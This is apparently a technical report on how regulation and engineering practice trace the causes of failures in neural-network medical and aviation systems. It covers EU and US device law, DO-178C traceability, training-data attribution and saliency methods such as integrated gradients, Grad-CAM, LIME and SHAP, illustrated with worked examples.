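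In the EU, Article 87 of the MDR requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident as soon as it finds that a causal link with its device exists or is reasonably possible. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health and 2 days for a serious public health threat. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This trend reporting suits a neural network whose errors look unremarkable individually.

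Article 89 then requires the manufacturer to "perform the necessary investigations in relation to the serious incident" without delay and to send the authority a final report with its findings. Unlike the American rule, it does not expressly require the manufacturer to evaluate the cause. But it forbids any investigation that alters the device in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes of the incident", unless the manufacturer tells the authority first, which implies that the legislators expected someone to look for causes. This restriction hardly limits the manufacturer of a neural network, because engineers can experiment on a copy as long as someone has kept the version that failed.

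None of these provisions specifies how far a manufacturer must trace a cause. A manufacturer could conclude that a missed collapse was "a false negative within known performance limits" and close the file. That describes the failure but barely explains it, since it identifies nothing that anyone could change. An authority could ask for more, but the rules contain no specific standard of explanation for it to cite.

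### What does the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act applies to many kinds of product and adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. On its policy page, *AI Act*, the European Commission gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act's main requirements on this point concern records and information for users, and it does not require makers to remove the difficulty itself.

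An AI device is generally high-risk if the MDR requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists classes IIa, IIb and III, which would include the collapsed-lung detector, but not most class I devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled devices qualify as high-risk.

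**Logging.** Article 12, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the product after sale and during operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for medical devices. The maker of a system that scores X-rays could therefore log the time, the software version and the score but not the image. To replay a failure, an engineer would then have to get the image from the hospital's archive. EASA's guidance is more specific and calls for enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs.

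The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough to comply where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For the detector, an investigator would want to know whether the radiologist saw the score and moved the X-ray because of it. The argument is less secure as a reading of the law, because Article 12 specifies the purposes of the logs but leaves most of their contents open.

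The Act's provenance duty is mainly in Article 11 and Annex IV, which require technical documentation of the design, the training methods and, where relevant, the origin and main characteristics of the training data. Under Article 18, the provider (here the manufacturer) must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation is likely to be more useful to an investigator than the Act's provisions on transparency.

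According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page, a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Here, the deployer is the hospital or clinic. The article also calls for instructions that describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could probably comply by stating what a score of 0.9 means, how often the detector is wrong and in which patients it performs poorly.

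The Medical Device Coordination Group takes a stronger view in its FAQ. It calls explainability a binding obligation and writes that manufacturers must ensure that deployers understand "the logic, limitations, and behaviour of AI components". However, the FAQ is not itself binding, and Article 13 concerns what a hospital needs to understand to use the output. Neither text specifies how faithful an explanation must be.

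Draft guidance from September 2025 repeats the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a listed harm (European Commission, 2025). "Indirectly" matters for diagnostic software because a wrong score usually harms a patient through a doctor's decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident, investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also avoid altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, a rule that closely follows Article 89 of the MDR.

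For medical devices, though, Article 73 requires notification only of breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Such a breach might occur if a detector unlawfully disadvantaged patients of one ethnic group. A missed collapse that injures a patient falls under the MDR's reporting system instead. The investigation duty in Article 73 follows a report under that article, so it probably adds nothing in an ordinary case of physical harm.

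**The right to an explanation.** Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and a product is not on that list simply because it is a medical device. Annex III does list emergency patient triage, so software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first might be covered. Even then, a hospital could answer that the software ranked the patient as low priority and a nurse accepted the ranking, without explaining what the network computed.

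The research group AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 is even narrower, because it applies only where data protection law gives a person no right to an explanation. That law's main provision covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it would normally exclude an X-ray that a radiologist reads.

### When do these articles reach medical devices?

Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on classification and most duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 13. Under the amended text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Articles 73 and 86, which are in a different chapter. But both apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice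 they should have little effect on devices before the classification rules apply.

A device already on the market on the start date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A detector that a company starts selling in 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore stay outside them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may affect some public hospitals.

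Recital 2 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for amending the law. European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Makers therefore have no harmonised standard that specifies what an adequate log contains.

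The Commission could also narrow these duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt acts specifying where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product law already gives equal or better protection. Risk management under Article 9 is an obvious candidate because it overlaps with the MDR. Logging is less likely to be limited, since the Medical Device Coordination Group describes it as something the AI Act introduces.

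A revision of the MDR that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 could bring a larger change. It aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025) and would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Articles 12 and 13 of the Act do not apply directly to products in Section B, which also covers aviation, and legislators have to write equivalent requirements into each sector's rules.

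In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council decided against that move in the Digital Omnibus. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, concludes that the plan will not go ahead, while Taylor Wessing expects legislators to settle the question mainly in the separate revision of the MDR. Taylor Wessing's reading seems safer, because the Omnibus did not resolve the device proposal, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) listed as pending in March. Until legislators decide otherwise, device makers have to prepare for both sets of rules.

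### FDA guidance and advice that doctors can check

The FDA has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates AI devices through its general device rules and non-binding guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in draft in January 2025, recommends that an application describe the model, its inputs and outputs, the training and test data, and performance in relevant groups of patients. It also discusses how a maker could monitor performance after sale. Separate guidance covers predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes to a model, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one.

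Both documents improve provenance, and change plans make it more important. If a maker updates the detector three times a year, an investigator has to know which version scored a particular X-ray. Neither document requires faithful explanations of individual outputs as a general condition of approval.

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals and enable them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. It must also work from medical information and not analyse medical images or certain other signals.

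The FDA's guidance on this provision, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. A program that recommends a drug because of a named guideline and three listed test results fits easily, since a doctor can look up the guideline and check the results. It is much less clear how a deep network could qualify. Its training data and accuracy help a doctor decide whether to trust it in general but do not show why it recommended a drug for this patient. A post-hoc explanation could offer a reason, but if the explanation is unfaithful, the doctor would be reviewing something other than the actual basis for the recommendation.

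Because the collapsed-lung detector analyses images, it cannot use this exemption, however well its maker explains it. Software that is exempt from device regulation is also not subject to the FDA's quality rules or Part 803, so its maker has no duty under them to report harm or evaluate the cause. The statute relies on doctors to catch bad recommendations when the software makes them.

### What if nobody can prove the cause?

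An injured patient who sues under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) must still normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The directive expressly treats software as a product. It also lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

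Article 10(4) applies when, even after disclosure, a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect, a causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant also shows that the defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and they mention a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. A patient whose collapsed lung went unnoticed might argue that a defect is likely by citing figures that show the detector performs poorly without a tube. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

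Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. From 2028, the new rules could interact with the AI Act. A court must presume a defect if a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under the recitals, this includes products without legally required means of logging.

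The directive lets a court award compensation without a causal trace. This is reasonable for a patient who cannot inspect the network, but it does not help engineers find the fault. The directive also gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep good evidence, because a manufacturer with the original image, version and logs might show that the detector flagged the X-ray and that the hospital's queue software did not act on the flag.

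### Which trace does each rule demand?

Medical device rules require causes to be identified in more places than aviation software standards do, but none prescribes an explainability method or sets a minimum level of faithfulness for explanations.

| Rule | Force or start date for AI devices | Requirements traceability | Provenance | Causal trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard | Yes, between requirements, tests and risk controls | Yes, for software versions | If possible |
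| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard | From hazards to verified risk controls | No | Possible causes only, before any failure |
| ISO 13485 | Binding in the US since 2 February 2026 | Yes, between design inputs and outputs | Yes, through design and change records | Yes, for nonconformities |
| 21 CFR 803 | Binding US law | No | Identity of the device | Yes, for each reportable event |
| MDR, Articles 87 to 89 | Binding EU law | No | No alteration that could hide a cause without notice | Implied by the duty to investigate |
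| AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | 2 August 2028 | Documentation of how the system meets the Act | Yes | Supporting data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | 2 August 2028 | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, 2 August 2028 | No | No alteration that could hide a cause without notice | For devices, only breaches of fundamental rights |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Annex III systems only, in practice from 2 December 2027 | No | No | No |
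| FDA guidance on AI devices | Non-binding | Evidence about the whole model | Yes | No |
| US decision-support exemption | Binding US law | No | No | No, only a basis that doctors can review |
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | No | Disclosure of existing evidence | Courts can presume the link |

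## Where does the trace from requirement to behaviour break?

Medical device standards let a maker link a requirement to a test of the whole network. DO-178C requires much finer links at levels A to C, so its chain is the best place to find where the trace breaks. The runway detector's requirement is to "detect every runway for which the aircraft is inside the approach cone". Engineers can link it upwards to the system requirement to calculate the aircraft's position, and they can write tests for it. The trace breaks at the next step, because they cannot refine it into low-level requirements.

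### Why can't engineers refine the requirement?

An engineer might begin a requirement for detecting runways with "find a grey four-sided area with white markings that narrows towards the horizon". But snow can hide the markings, low sun can make wet asphalt look white, and a taxiway or a straight road may also fit the description. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues argue in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) that neither text nor modelling techniques can define every way a runway might look. Developers therefore collect huge numbers of images and hope that these will complete the requirement.

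Aravantinos and Diehl give a more general reason. If engineers could break the requirement down into smaller, precise ones, they could write the function by hand and would not need a network. Developers use deep networks for tasks where such attempts have failed, and in computer vision networks outperformed decades of hand-made solutions. The trace therefore breaks because of the task more than the network. The argument holds only "generally", in their words, because engineers can often refine part of a task. The landing system already separates finding the runway from calculating the position, which takes only ordinary geometry. Splitting a system this way shrinks the untraceable part, but some of the system can still be specified only by examples.

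*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes a way round this by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can write code from it without further information, as DO-178C requires. But DO-178C also requires a link between low-level and high-level requirements, and nobody can say which weights deal with the approach cone. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every objective there. At the higher levels, they consider the traceability objectives unachievable for a learned model.

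### Why does structural coverage lose its meaning?

In the altitude alert, the altitudes determine whether the alarm line runs, so incomplete tests leave a visible gap in structural coverage. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and every image passes through all of them. The weights distinguish a good detector from a useless one, but a coverage tool treats them as data. *DeepXplore* (2017) reached 100% code coverage on every network it tested with ten randomly chosen inputs, and a single input can be enough. One picture of a sunlit runway could therefore give full coverage without testing how the detector performs in fog.

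*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Its neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons, and in three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they activated between 0.3% and 1.5%. Other researchers have adapted MC/DC. In the version that *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes, the tests must show that each neuron in one layer can independently affect each neuron in the next.

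These measures can distinguish a small test set from a large one, but a high score does not mean that the tests are good at finding errors. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each on one image network. Some of the images were adversarial, meaning they had been changed slightly to cause errors. Sets with a larger share of adversarial images tended to have lower MC/DC-style coverage (correlation −0.54).

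*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points to the more basic problem that engineers cannot decide in advance what an individual neuron should mean. So a reviewer cannot compare a neuron that never activates with the requirements, as they could an unused line of ordinary code.

### What can engineers trace instead?

Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the missing low-level requirements with the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration. Linking every image in the runway collection directly to the approach-cone requirement would be too general to justify any particular image, so they add a "domain coverage model", which divides the operating conditions into parts. For the runway detector, these might be ranges of distance and angle, types of weather and positions of the sun. Each image is linked to the parts it matches,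 and each part to the requirement. If too many images match one part, the division is too coarse to be useful. If hardly any do, the division is too fine or the data have a gap.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built such links for a network that reads airport signs. They wrote data requirements for the airport, weather, time of day, distance and camera position, tagged the images accordingly and generated a table that links each requirement to its files. The table lists 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. These weather tags cover 480 images, but the time-of-day tags cover 552, so a reviewer could ask what the weather was in the other 72. If the system later misread a sign in snow, an investigator could quickly find that snow made up less than a tenth of the data.

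Such a table documents the data, not the network's behaviour. When a safety conference rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, one reviewer objected that their scheme gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is fair, because 48 snowy images show that someone considered snow, but not that the network learned to handle it. The sign project had the same difficulty. Of the 23 objectives its developers analysed for level C, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model. For the other five, which included the trace between low-level and high-level requirements, they relied on a second, dissimilar network and a monitor that blocks the output when the two networks disagree.

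The link from data to weights depends on good record-keeping. Image collections are too large for ordinary version control, so the sign project stored them on a separate server and kept a small text file under version control that identifies the exact files. Engineers can in principle repeat the training using the architecture, the learning configuration and that text file. Aravantinos and Diehl also considered linking each weight to the images that influenced it most, but rejected this because nobody could interpret the result.

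Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each version of the network would link to the previous one and include a score showing the improvement. An investigator might then discover that version 7 replaced version 6 because it found more runways overall, although it found fewer in low sun. The investigator could learn about the low-sun result only if somebody had measured it separately. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could hand over only the final version and claim it was the first. Suppliers may also object that a full history would reveal trade secrets.

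### Is the installed network the one that engineers trained?

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert it into code for an embedded processor. The conversion can change the network's results slightly. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c), and the two machines may add in a different order. Reproducing every bit is possible but takes a lot of work.

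In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a less demanding method. Engineers describe the trained network in a form that does not depend on the training software. The description can be purely mathematical, or it can also specify the number format, the order of operations and, at its most detailed, how the hardware carries them out. The engineers then calculate how far the installed network's outputs may differ from the trained network's before a requirement is at risk. If the largest permitted error is 1.0 and the trained network's largest error in testing was 0.55, a difference of up to 0.45 is safe on those test inputs, because at worst the difference adds to the trained network's error. They repeat this for each performance measure and use the smallest margin.

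Valot and colleagues tried this on two small helicopter networks. For one that estimates the aircraft's weight, the strictest margin was 0.008. Over 4,288 test samples, the version on the embedded processor never differed from the trained one by more than 0.0000007. A version with a coarser number format differed by up to 0.02 and failed. This is convincing evidence for these networks, but it comes from sampled inputs and does not prove a limit for all inputs. The team also had to rebuild one network by hand because the available code generators did not support one of its operations.

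The match is good enough for most analysis on the ground. An investigator should still replay a failure on the installed version, because a tiny difference could move a borderline score across the detection threshold.

### Which training images caused a miss?

Together, these records connect a faulty detector to its whole training set, but they don't identify the images responsible for a particular miss. Training-data attribution tries to identify them by estimating how the output would have changed if a given image had not been in the training set. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the detector once for each of the roughly 110,000 images in the runway collection, which is impractical. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the change without retraining.

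Let L(z, w) be the loss on training example z with weights w, and let R(w) be the average loss over all n examples. Ideally, training ends at the weights ŵ where R is lowest, so the slope ∇R(ŵ) is zero. The influence function follows in five steps:

1. Give example z a small extra weight ε. The new best weights, w′, minimise R(w) + εL(z, w), so ∇R(w′) + ε∇L(z, w′) = 0.
2. If ε is small, w′ is close to ŵ, and ∇R(w′) ≈ H(w′ − ŵ). The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how quickly the slopes of R change as the weights change.
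3. Combining the two and solving for the shift in the weights gives w′ − ŵ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, ŵ).
4. Each example already counts for 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The weights then shift by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, ŵ).
5. To get the effect on one output f, multiply this shift by ∇f(ŵ), the sensitivity of that output to each weight. The result is (1/n)∇f(ŵ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, ŵ).

Koh and Liang use the loss on a test example as the output in the last step.

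For example, a toy detector with a single weight w multiplies a runway's contrast x by w to produce a score. Its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the label. The training set has two faint runways, each with contrast 0.5 and label 0.5, and two clear runways with contrast 1, one labelled 1 and the other wrongly labelled 0. Training gives w = 0.6, so the detector scores a clear runway at only 0.6.

For this model, H is the average of x², which is 0.625. The slope of the loss on the mislabelled image is (0.6 × 1 − 0) × 1 = 0.6. Removing that image should raise w by ¼ × 0.6 ÷ 0.625 = 0.24, which would give a clear runway a score of 0.84, but retraining on the other three images gives a score of 1.

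| Image removed | Estimated score for a clear runway | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One faint runway | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Clear runway, correct label | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Clear runway, wrong label | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The estimates rank the images correctly and identify the mislabelled one. They understate the larger changes because each image is a quarter of the data, too much to count as a small change. In a simple model like this one, the gap between the estimated and actual changes shrinks as the training set grows.

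Investigators may care more about images that were never collected. A ranking of the existing images can't directly reveal a shortage of images showing runways in low sun. The formula can also estimate the effect of adding a new image, with ε set to +1/n, but somebody first has to suspect the shortage and find suitable images.

### How well do the estimates match retraining?

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model that meets the assumptions, the estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of retraining. They also reported useful estimates for a small neural network with about 2,600 weights.

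Tracing behaviour to training examples is harder in larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured how well the estimated ranking of training examples by influence correlated with the ranking from retraining. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it considerably.

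The retraining results used to check influence estimates are also open to question. In the flower experiments, Basu and colleagues started each retraining from the already trained weights, but an investigator wants to know what would have happened if the image had never been in the training data. On ImageNet, they found that the measured effects of retraining were noisy. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examined how researchers check the estimates.

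*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers trained one language model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were very probably the source. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest came from the removed group. With the best method, the share was up to 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another, and at most 35% for facts. For the second pattern, an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time.

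Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, so the rankings were far from random. But an investigator who treated the top ten as the cause would often be wrong. These results come from language models with one training run per setting, so the success rate for a runway detector could be higher or lower.

Newer methods avoid the assumption about a single lowest point by calculating a metagradient, which measures how the final output would change if an example had counted slightly more or less throughout the actual training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) did this for models with up to 2 billion weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that its method takes about as much compute as the training itself and predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly. *GUILD* (2026) uses the technique in robotics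 to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's performance.

These methods are much more promising for investigations, but the maker must have kept everything needed to repeat the training run, including the order of the images. In the 2025 work, metagradients also predicted behaviour well only after changes to the training procedure. If the maker did not plan for those changes, engineers might have to apply the method to a newly trained network instead of the one that failed.

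### What changes with a different random seed?

The seed usually determines the order of the training images as well as the starting weights. Basu and colleagues note that different starting weights can lead to very different final weights with a similar loss. Two networks with the same test score therefore don't necessarily fail on the same images. Suppose two runway detectors are tested on 10,000 images, each showing one runway, and both find 98% of the runways. Each misses 200, but one might fail mostly in haze and the other mostly on short runways.

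This makes retraining once with new data a poor test of what caused a failure. Suppose engineers suspect a shortage of low-sun images, add 2,000 of them and retrain, and the new detector finds the runway that the old one missed. If 70% of detectors trained on the original data would have found it anyway, the result is little evidence that the shortage caused the miss. The engineers need several runs with the extra images and several without. Even six misses in 20 runs without them and one in 20 with them would be fairly weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

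*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence in a way that accounts for variation between training runs. It treats each run as a random draw and measures how removing an example changes the distribution of possible outputs. In a small demonstration, removing one example shifted the average output only modestly but made the outputs vary far more from run to run. A method that looked only at averages would have ranked that example too low. The spread matters for a safety-critical detector because a few runs can produce a dangerous network even when the average is acceptable.

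Measuring such effects directly takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 to measure the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a small language model's training data, because it repeated every comparison with 50 random seeds. Investigators can reduce the number of runs by testing a few groups of images, such as all those taken in low sun, instead of individual images.

To learn about the particular network that failed, they can repeat its training with the original seed and image order but without the suspect images. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a useful control, which is to remove the same number of random images instead and see whether the output changes just as much. If it does, the test gives no reason to single out the suspect images as the cause.

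A causal claim about training data must therefore be about probabilities, for example "with more low-sun images, the chance of training a detector that misses this runway falls from 30% to 5%". Such a claim fits Annex 13's definition of a contributing factor, which also refers to likelihood. To support it, the maker needs complete provenance records and enough computing power to train the detector dozens of times.

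## What do heat maps and feature scores show about a single decision?

Attribution methods score each input feature for its part in one output. Retraining a detector dozens of times can show which training images made a miss more likely, but it takes much more computation than attribution and reveals little about what the network responded to in the image it got wrong. For an image network, attribution scores usually appear as a heat map. A heat map for the collapsed-lung detector might have a red patch over the chest tube. The meaning of the patch depends on the method, because the methods measure different things.

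### Scores based on gradients

In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for an input x, such as 0.9 for "collapsed lung", and xᵢ is one feature of the input, such as the brightness of a single pixel.

A gradient map colours each pixel i by the size of the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these slopes to draw maps for individual images. The software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score to find the slope for every pixel. The map shows where a very small change in brightness would change the score most. It doesn't show the effect of a large change, such as erasing the tube.

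Slopes can also mislead when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The software blends the two in changing proportions, finds the slopes for each blend, averages them, and multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline:

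IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, 20 to 300 blends are enough. The integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero whatever the network does with it. This is a problem for X-rays of a collapsed lung, where the escaped air looks dark.

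Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. Many image networks have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter k produces a grid of numbers, Aᵏ, that records how strongly it responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the grids from the last such layer in two steps:

αₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all cells of the grid

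map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ estimates how much the score would rise if filter k responded more strongly, and the map shows where the filters that support the score were active. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell would cover 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. That is much wider than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The second step also removes everything that lowered the score, which is what an engineer would most want to see after a missed collapse. Running the method on −f instead would recover this information.

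### Scores passed back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe for a simple network, neuron k has a relevance Rₖ. Each neuron i that feeds it gets a share in proportion to its contribution, which is its activity aᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢₖ:

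share of neuron i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If a neuron with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons in the layer below, they get relevance of 0.4 and 0.2. The software works back layer by layer, adding up each neuron's shares from the layer above and dividing the total among the neurons below, until it reaches the pixels. The relevance in every layer adds up to the score f(x), so the method divides the score itself among the pixels.

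Bach and colleagues acknowledge that relevance can be divided in many ways that keep the total constant, and that some of them are meaningless. The formula also fails when the contributions add up to zero, so engineers modify it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* adds a constant to the denominator for the network's final layer and uses a different rule for the convolutional layers. Two engineers could therefore apply relevance propagation to the same failure and get different maps.

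### Scores from removing parts of the input

LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the software splits the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and runs the network on each altered image z. It then fits a simple formula g, which adds up one number for each patch still visible, by minimising

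Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to altered images that resemble the original, and Ω(g) limits the number of patches in the formula. The fitted numbers are the scores, which estimate how much each patch adds to the network's output for images close to this one, assuming the effects add up. The software can also report how well g fits, and a poor fit can warn that this assumption fails. Ribeiro and colleagues note that patches cannot explain some behaviour. If a network calls sepia photographs "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. Haze across a whole runway image would cause the same difficulty.

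SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players. Let v(S) be the network's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Adding feature i changes this by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the size of the change can depend on which features are already in S. With M features, the Shapley value averages the change over every order in which they could be added:

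φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

Lundberg and Lee prove that only SHAP scores have all three of these properties: the scores and a base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

The proof takes v as given, but somebody has to choose it. A network cannot run on half an image, so the software has to fill in the missing part. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over the values that are likely given the visible part. This is hard to compute, so common shortcuts treat the features as independent or insert an average value. An X-ray filled in this way may not look like any real patient's. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature. Twenty patches give more than a million sets, so in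 practice the software estimates the scores from a sample.

### Which sensor set off the alarm?

A hypothetical smoke alarm with two sensors shows how these methods differ. The sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1. The alarm's output is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), and it sounds when f reaches 1. Both sensors read 1, and the baseline for each is 0.

The readings add up to 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change in either has no effect and both gradients are 0. For integrated gradients, both readings rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for each sensor is 1 until both readings reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each sensor scores 0.5. For the Shapley value, the first sensor added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each sensor comes first in one of the two orders, so each again scores 0.5. If an engineer resets one sensor to 0, the output stays at 1.

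LIME's scores depend on how the four combinations of readings are weighted. Each sensor gets 0.5 if all four count equally, but 0.2 if each reset cuts a combination's weight to a quarter (leaving out the penalty Ω). Relevance propagation's scores depend even on how the network is wired. Engineers could build the alarm as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) or as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the two versions always have the same output. With a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero, the formula above gives each sensor 0 in the first version and about 0.5 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this kind of dependence a serious flaw, because the alarm behaves the same either way.

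| Method | Score for each sensor | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Effect of a tiny change in one reading |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | Share of the rise from the baseline, with both readings rising together |
| Relevance propagation | 0 or 0.5 | Share of the output passed back through a particular network |
| LIME | 0.5 or less | Slope of a simple formula fitted to altered readings |
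| Shapley value (SHAP) | 0.5 | Average effect of adding the sensor, over both orders |
| Resetting one sensor | 0 | Effect of one reading on its own |

(Grad-CAM does not apply, since the alarm has no convolutional layer.)

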